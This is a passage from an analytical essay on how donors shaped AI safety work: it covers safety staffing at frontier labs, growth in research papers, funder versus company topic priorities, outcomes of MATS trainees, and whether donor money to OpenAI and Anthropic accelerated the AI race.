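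The biggest gap is at the frontier labs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated the labs' safety staff in March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI had about 200 people on safety, whereas the technical list has only 15 people there. The summary gives a combined figure of about 373 safety staff, among more than 11,000 employees, for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The lists have 105 people at the first three and none at xAI. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 raises the total to about 1,380 and the companies' share from 16% to 33%, while the charities' share falls from 53% to 43%.

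Even that may be far too low. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large labs. But it estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training, mostly in the labs' ordinary product teams. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people working on major AI risks. The total depends heavily on whether it includes engineers who make commercial chatbots follow instructions.

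Known donations rose five- to sevenfold between 2022 and 2025, depending on whether the 2022 figure includes the FTX Future Fund, while the field's headcount nearly tripled. Higher pay, more computing and multi-year grants probably explain much of the difference.

### What would have happened without the donors?

The growth in AI safety papers looks mostly like a response to the technology. AI became much more capable, and the public much more worried about it, in the same years that donors gave more. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers accepted at leading research venues in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

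Safety organisations could not have produced an eightfold rise in papers in two years by hiring, since their technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. Most of the extra papers must have come from researchers elsewhere who took up the subject after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many of these researchers probably had other sources of money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which counted the funders acknowledged in papers, found that public and nonprofit institutions were the main supporters of AI research in general. It doesn't separate out safety research, so some of those nonprofits could be effective altruist donors.

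Policy work also sped up around 2023, when governments began to open AI safety institutes. The institutes hired around 150 of the people in the table, and would probably have hired most of them even without donor funding in the field.

Some of the field's growth came from people who already did charitable work. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field. He reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, which he attributed partly to organisations moving staff from other subjects. Rethink Priorities, for example, had started a think tank on AI policy.

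The collapse of FTX provides a rough test of whether funding affected the number of new groups. Of the technical groups on the 2025 list, 14 date from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 15 from 2024. The number fell in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, when interest in AI risk was rising quickly but donors had just lost one of their largest funds. This is consistent with a shortage of money holding back new groups, but the numbers are small and the list leaves out most groups that have closed. At least five of the groups from 2024 are companies, so investors paid for part of the recovery.

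Donors probably deserve credit for most of the independent research charities, because hardly anyone else was paying for that work. They deserve much less credit for the boom in papers, and very little for the teams inside governments and AI labs.

### Which topics do companies and donors choose?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and groups them by the topic each fits best.

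A few months later Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million of grants in 21 areas of technical research. Its guide to these areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), marks the funder's favourites with a star and those for which it would set a high bar with a dagger. Some areas have both marks.

| Topic | Share of the companies' papers | Place in Open Philanthropy's call |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | One related area, not a favourite |
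| Interpretability | 24% | Several areas, with practical uses a favourite |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Favourite |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical proofs of how a system will behave | 3% | Closest area faced a high bar |
| Model organisms: small models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1% | Similar experiments were favourites |
| Control: keeping a model safe even if it has bad intentions | 0% | Favourite |
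| Multi-agent safety: dangers from AI systems interacting | 0% | No area of its own |

Delaney and colleagues explain the companies' choices by asking whether a topic helps a firm's reputation, helps it comply with regulations, or makes its models more useful. Research on human feedback does well on these criteria because it makes chatbots more polite and more helpful. Model organisms do badly, since a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, and evidence that it knew about a danger could count against it in court.

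The comparison has limits. A call for proposals shows what a donor wanted to fund, which may differ from what it funded. Companies also leave some research unpublished, and the search missed some of DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems.

Donors seem to have paid for work that companies had neglected, and control is the best example. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about it, from the donor-funded Redwood Research. They predicted that companies would take up the topic if outsiders showed it was promising. By the end of 2025, Arb Research was listing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among those working on control. The companies might have reached the same idea on their own, though probably later, because they had also begun to use AI agents that could do real damage.

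Donors left other gaps. Open Philanthropy's call had no separate area for multi-agent safety, though the nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation supports such work. The British government's research agency ARIA has a programme on safety by design.

In a larger study of how people use AI in everyday life, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They used AI models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with high-risk uses.

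Overall, the universities had published a little over twice as many papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation and almost six times as many on medicine. Only six company papers dealt with how AI influences people's behaviour, for example by flattering or persuading them. No paper from either group studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the scarcity of research on high-risk subjects. But universities also published little on them: all the high-risk subjects together made up 6% of their papers, compared with 4% of the companies'. One likely reason is that the companies rarely share their records of how people use their products.

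Open Philanthropy's 21 areas don't cover these everyday harms, so its call did little to offset companies' neglect of them. Other foundations have paid for some of this work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study.

### Where donor-funded trainees go

Donors also pay to bring new people into the field. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks, says it could not run its programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. For summer 2026, it advertised housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing for each fellow. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS made about 120 offers.

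By then MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents to an earlier survey worked on alignment or control, but only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. The share among all eligible alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did.

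Even complete records would not show how many of these people entered safety research because of MATS. Anyone selected from a pool with 18 applicants per place could probably have entered the field without it. A fairer test would follow the last applicants whom mentors accepted and the first on the waiting list for several years, then compare the two groups.

Some trainees end up building more capable AI. In the 2024 survey, three MATS alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One of the two also worked on alignment. According to a rough count in 2025, about 30 (4.5%) of nearly 650 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, were at frontier labs outside their safety teams. This is a real drawback for donors who fear faster AI progress, but a small one, since about 80%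 of the fellows were working on safety.

The field now has more trainees than it can absorb. Fellowships in technical research expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise beginners. Organisations without enough supervisors hire only people who can work almost independently, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

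AI tools may make this worse. Senior engineers can spot bad AI-written code and have it fixed, while juniors often accept it. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Donors can fund more fellowships quickly, but they can't quickly increase the number of people with ten years' experience.

Charities compete with AI labs for these experienced people. A charity that can afford 50 people at $200,000 each could afford only five if it had to match a lab's offers of $2 million. The labs don't compete for everyone, since they use their existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that involve putting safety research into products. The competition therefore probably hurts charities mainly in hiring research leaders, the people they need most. No published survey shows how many research leaders turned down a charity because of pay.

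When a fellow joins a lab's safety team, donors have in effect paid to train a company employee. They may still be happy with that if the team does useful work that the lab would not have hired someone else to do.

### Did altruistic money speed up AI?

A more serious charge is that donors helped to create the race they feared. The argument is that donors kept OpenAI going and launched Anthropic with their money, and persuaded talented people, by supporting the labs, that working at one was a good way to make AI safer. Competition between the two labs and Google would then have led all three to release stronger models sooner. The charge is credible only to the extent that evidence supports each of these steps.

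The 2017 grant to OpenAI probably made little direct difference. OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have covered about seven months at that rate. A rough estimate of the delay without the grant is:

*expected delay = chance that nobody would have replaced the money × time the money paid for*

If that chance was one in three and progress depended on spending in a simple way, the expected delay is a little over two months. The estimate would be too low if the grant had saved OpenAI from closing, but there is no sign that it did. Microsoft's billion dollars in 2019 mattered far more.

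Investors close to effective altruism probably helped Anthropic become a strong competitor in the AI industry, and sooner than it otherwise would have. The two funding rounds that Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried led raised $704 million before the company had a product on sale. Google bought its stake only in early 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be. Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's best models and could surely have raised some money from ordinary investors in 2021, but perhaps less of it, or on terms that gave them less freedom.

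The evidence on talent is thin. Training programmes can't explain much of the labs' early progress, because MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, after Anthropic's founding. Anthropic's founders were already building large models at OpenAI, so their departure at first moved talent from one lab to another. Donors may have had more effect through their approval, if it persuaded safety-minded engineers to join labs they would otherwise have avoided, but nobody has counted how many did so.

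Safety research may have sped up AI more than any of these recruits did, because reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots better products as well as safer ones. Commercial engineers might have developed the method anyway, since companies benefit from models that do what customers ask.

Anthropic's record on releases is mixed. The company has said that it trained a first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, so Anthropic did not start the rush to release chatbots. But in early 2024 it released models that were arguably the best available, although it had reportedly said privately that it would not push the frontier forward.

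Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They cite reporting that it may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and they also link the decline to its move from pure research to building Gemini, Google's main AI product. The timing suggests that Google was responding mainly to competition from OpenAI.

The funding history complicates the critics' argument. OpenAI did most to start the race, but donors close to effective altruism provided only a small part of its money. They mattered much more to Anthropic, which joined after the race had begun. Anthropic may well have sped it up, but the available evidence doesn't show by how much.

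### Would others have stepped in, and did the labs change the industry?

Defenders of these donors often reply that other investors would have funded OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. This is fairly convincing for OpenAI, while for Anthropic it is plausible from 2023 onwards and much less certain before that.

If the money was easy to replace, as this reply claims, it did little harm, but it can't have done much good either. Donors can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that it mattered who invested. For example, an ordinary venture firm might have demanded more control of Anthropic's board or an earlier product. That is possible, but it would mean that these investors share some responsibility for what Anthropic became.

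The other common reply is that safety-minded labs improved the whole industry. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta, which had none in mid-2024.

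The order of events is consistent with other companies having copied Anthropic, but governments could also have pushed them, since governments organised the summit, and European guidance and a Californian law now cover the same ground. A company can also rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. The policies make up for some of the acceleration only if they have led companies to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as delay a release or add a safeguard.

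Most of the evidence that could settle these questions is in private files.

| Question | What would support the critics | What would support the donors |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have paid? | OpenAI in 2017 and Anthropic in 2021–22 had no comparable offers | They turned other money away |
| Did donors bring in talent? | Early staff joined because safety donors approved of the lab | They would have joined a similar lab anyway |
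| Did more competition speed up releases? | Rivals brought launches forward because of Anthropic | Launch dates depended on OpenAI, or on when models were ready |
| Did safety-minded labs change practice? | Rivals wrote their policies for governments and never held anything back | Rivals borrowed from Anthropic's policy, and it changed what they released |

Some of these files could still become public, as OpenAI's 2017 emails did during Elon Musk's lawsuit. The most useful would be Anthropic's fundraising records from 2021 and 2022, which should show who else offered to invest, how much, and what they wanted in return.
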